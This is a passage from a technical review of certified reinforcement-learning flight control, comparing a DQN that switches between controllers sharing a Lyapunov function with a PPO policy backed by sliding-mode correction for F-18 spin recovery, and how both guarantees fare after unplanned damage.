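| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and actuator strength | 100% / 20% | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Sensor delay of 60 ms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
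| Wrong model, 1.5 m/s wind, noise and delay | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

With the exact model, the DQN with the shared P reduced the hovering error by 18% compared with the fixed controller, from 1.3 to 1.1 centimetres. The gain is small, and the fixed controller was the middle one in the library. A faster one might have reduced the difference.

These flights started deep inside the certified set, with V at about a thousandth of ρ, so they hardly tested the certificate. A separate test started closer to the edge, with V up to 90% of ρ. In 700 flights with the exact model, some with random switching, V never exceeded ρ.

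The delay results are weaker evidence for sharing a certificate than they appear, because the uncertified library also has a wider range of gains. Its fastest controllers respond 6.6 times as strongly to a position error as its middle one, compared with 2.1 times in the certified library. Strong responses to old measurements tend to cause oscillation, whatever the certificate. A fairer test would compare libraries with equally strong controllers. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, none of the three stayed safe.

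### A learned command that a stronger controller can overrule

A library limits the learner to a short list of commands. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, Sayyed and Sinha (2026) instead let a learned policy command any deflection within limits and added a correction from a conventional controller. They used this to recover a simulated F-18 fighter from a spin.

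Sayyed and Sinha trained the policy with PPO for 120 million time steps, equivalent to about two weeks of flying, and it does no further learning in flight.

The correction comes from *sliding-mode control*. This method combines an error, its rate of change and its accumulated total into one number s. As long as s stays at zero, the error dies away. The controller pushes s towards zero, and the push never drops below a fixed minimum ε, however small s is. The combined command is

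u = u_learned + ζ u_sliding

The *authority factor* ζ sets the share of the sliding-mode controller. With it, s changes at the rate

−ζ(K√|s| + ε) sign(s) + δ + d

Here K is a gain, d is the disturbance, and δ is the effect of the learned command's error. Limits on deflection and rate bound the learned command, and therefore δ. If ζε is larger than the worst-case δ and d combined, s always moves towards zero.

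Suppose the worst learned error contributes 3 units per second and the worst gust contributes 1. With ε = 5 and ζ = 1, s shrinks by at least 1 unit per second even if the policy outputs the worst command allowed. The bound ensures that the correction can outweigh the policy's error, though the policy may still be poor.

### Where the proof stops

Sayyed and Sinha set ζ to 1 when the error in angle of attack, sideslip or bank exceeds about 3°, and to 0 closer to the target, where the policy alone controls the aircraft. The proof cannot apply there, because it would require 0 to be larger than the combined error and disturbance. They argue that the mismatch stayed within its bound in this region in simulation, but nothing counters the mismatch until the aircraft drifts out of the region.

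The proof also assumes that the whole combined command reaches the control surfaces. If the rudder is already at its 30° limit, a correction in the same direction does nothing. A controller may well need full rudder in a spin.

### Spin recovery in simulation

| Controller | Recovery of angle of attack | Control movements |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | Fastest | Rapid oscillation |
| Sliding mode alone | About 8 to 10 s later | Smoother |
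| Both | Almost as fast as the policy alone | Much less oscillation |

The combination also had the smallest overshoot in sideslip. The correction helped more when the policy had trained for only 10 million steps. That policy alone oscillated, overshot and left a persistent yaw rate, but the yaw rate died away with the correction.

In most of 1,000 further flights from random starting conditions, the combined controller ended within about half a degree of the target angle of attack. Sayyed and Sinha did not vary the aircraft's aerodynamics or add disturbances in these flights, and they did not repeat the flights with either controller alone.

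The comparison is based on a single training run. Sayyed and Sinha acknowledge that the policy's commands were not filtered when it flew alone. Some of the smoother control may therefore come from the filter rather than the sliding-mode correction.

### Compared with correcting the learner

With a library, as with a mask, the aircraft always executes the action the policy proposes, so the DQN avoids the outdated entries of Feith's altitude task. The combined F-18 controller would lose this advantage if its policy learned in flight, because the sliding-mode term would cancel part of the policy's mistakes. The policy could then learn incorrectly from the result, as the drone's add-on did without hedging.

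Krasowski and colleagues found, however, that replacing unsafe actions worked better on average in their pendulum and quadrotor tests than masking them so that the learner could not choose them. For continuous commands, their mask could allow only a range centered on the middle of the full range, which may have excluded useful commands. They also warn that a learner with only one or a few permitted actions cannot learn properly.

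A library has a similar weakness, since the learner can never fly better than the best sequence of the library's controllers. More varied controllers would offer more to learn, but they are less likely to share a Lyapunov function. For the F-18, a tighter bound on the learned command would make it easier to correct but bring the aircraft closer to the slow recovery of sliding mode alone. A safety layer allows the full range of commands wherever they pass its safety check.

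### After damage that nobody planned for

All these guarantees depend on a model of the undamaged aircraft. Consider a single error that grows by 200% of its size per second without control, and a library of three controllers with gains of 3, 4 and 5. The error grows at the rate (2 − bk)e, where k is the gain and b is the control effectiveness:

| Control effectiveness b | Gain 3 | Gain 4 | Gain 5 |
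|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (undamaged) | −1e | −2e | −3e |
| 0.5 | +0.5e | 0 | −0.5e |
| 0.3 | +1.1e | +0.8e | +0.5e |

Before the damage, all three controllers shrink V = e². When the effectiveness halves, only the strongest still shrinks it. A frozen DQN would keep choosing controllers based on what it learned on the undamaged aircraft. One that kept learning might find the controller that works, but the error could grow while it tried the others. At an effectiveness of 0.3, all three fail because the learner needs a gain of 7 or more, and no controller in the library has one.

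The flight computer could re-estimate b and remove the controllers that no longer shrink V. This would require a correct estimate of control effectiveness soon after the damage, which the Citation's controller twice failed to obtain even on an intact aircraft. Designers could also add controllers for particular failures in advance, but each addition makes a shared function harder to find.

Sliding-mode control tolerates some damage without identifying it, because it can overcome the resulting error like any other. In the earlier example, the guarantee holds while the learned command's error stays below 4. If damage halves the effect of the control surfaces, the minimum push drops from 5 to 2.5, and the permitted error drops to 1.5. A jammed rudder is worse, because the controller needs three working surfaces to control three angles. Sayyed and Sinha propose falling back to sliding mode alone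 in unfamiliar conditions, but that controller uses the same model of the surfaces.
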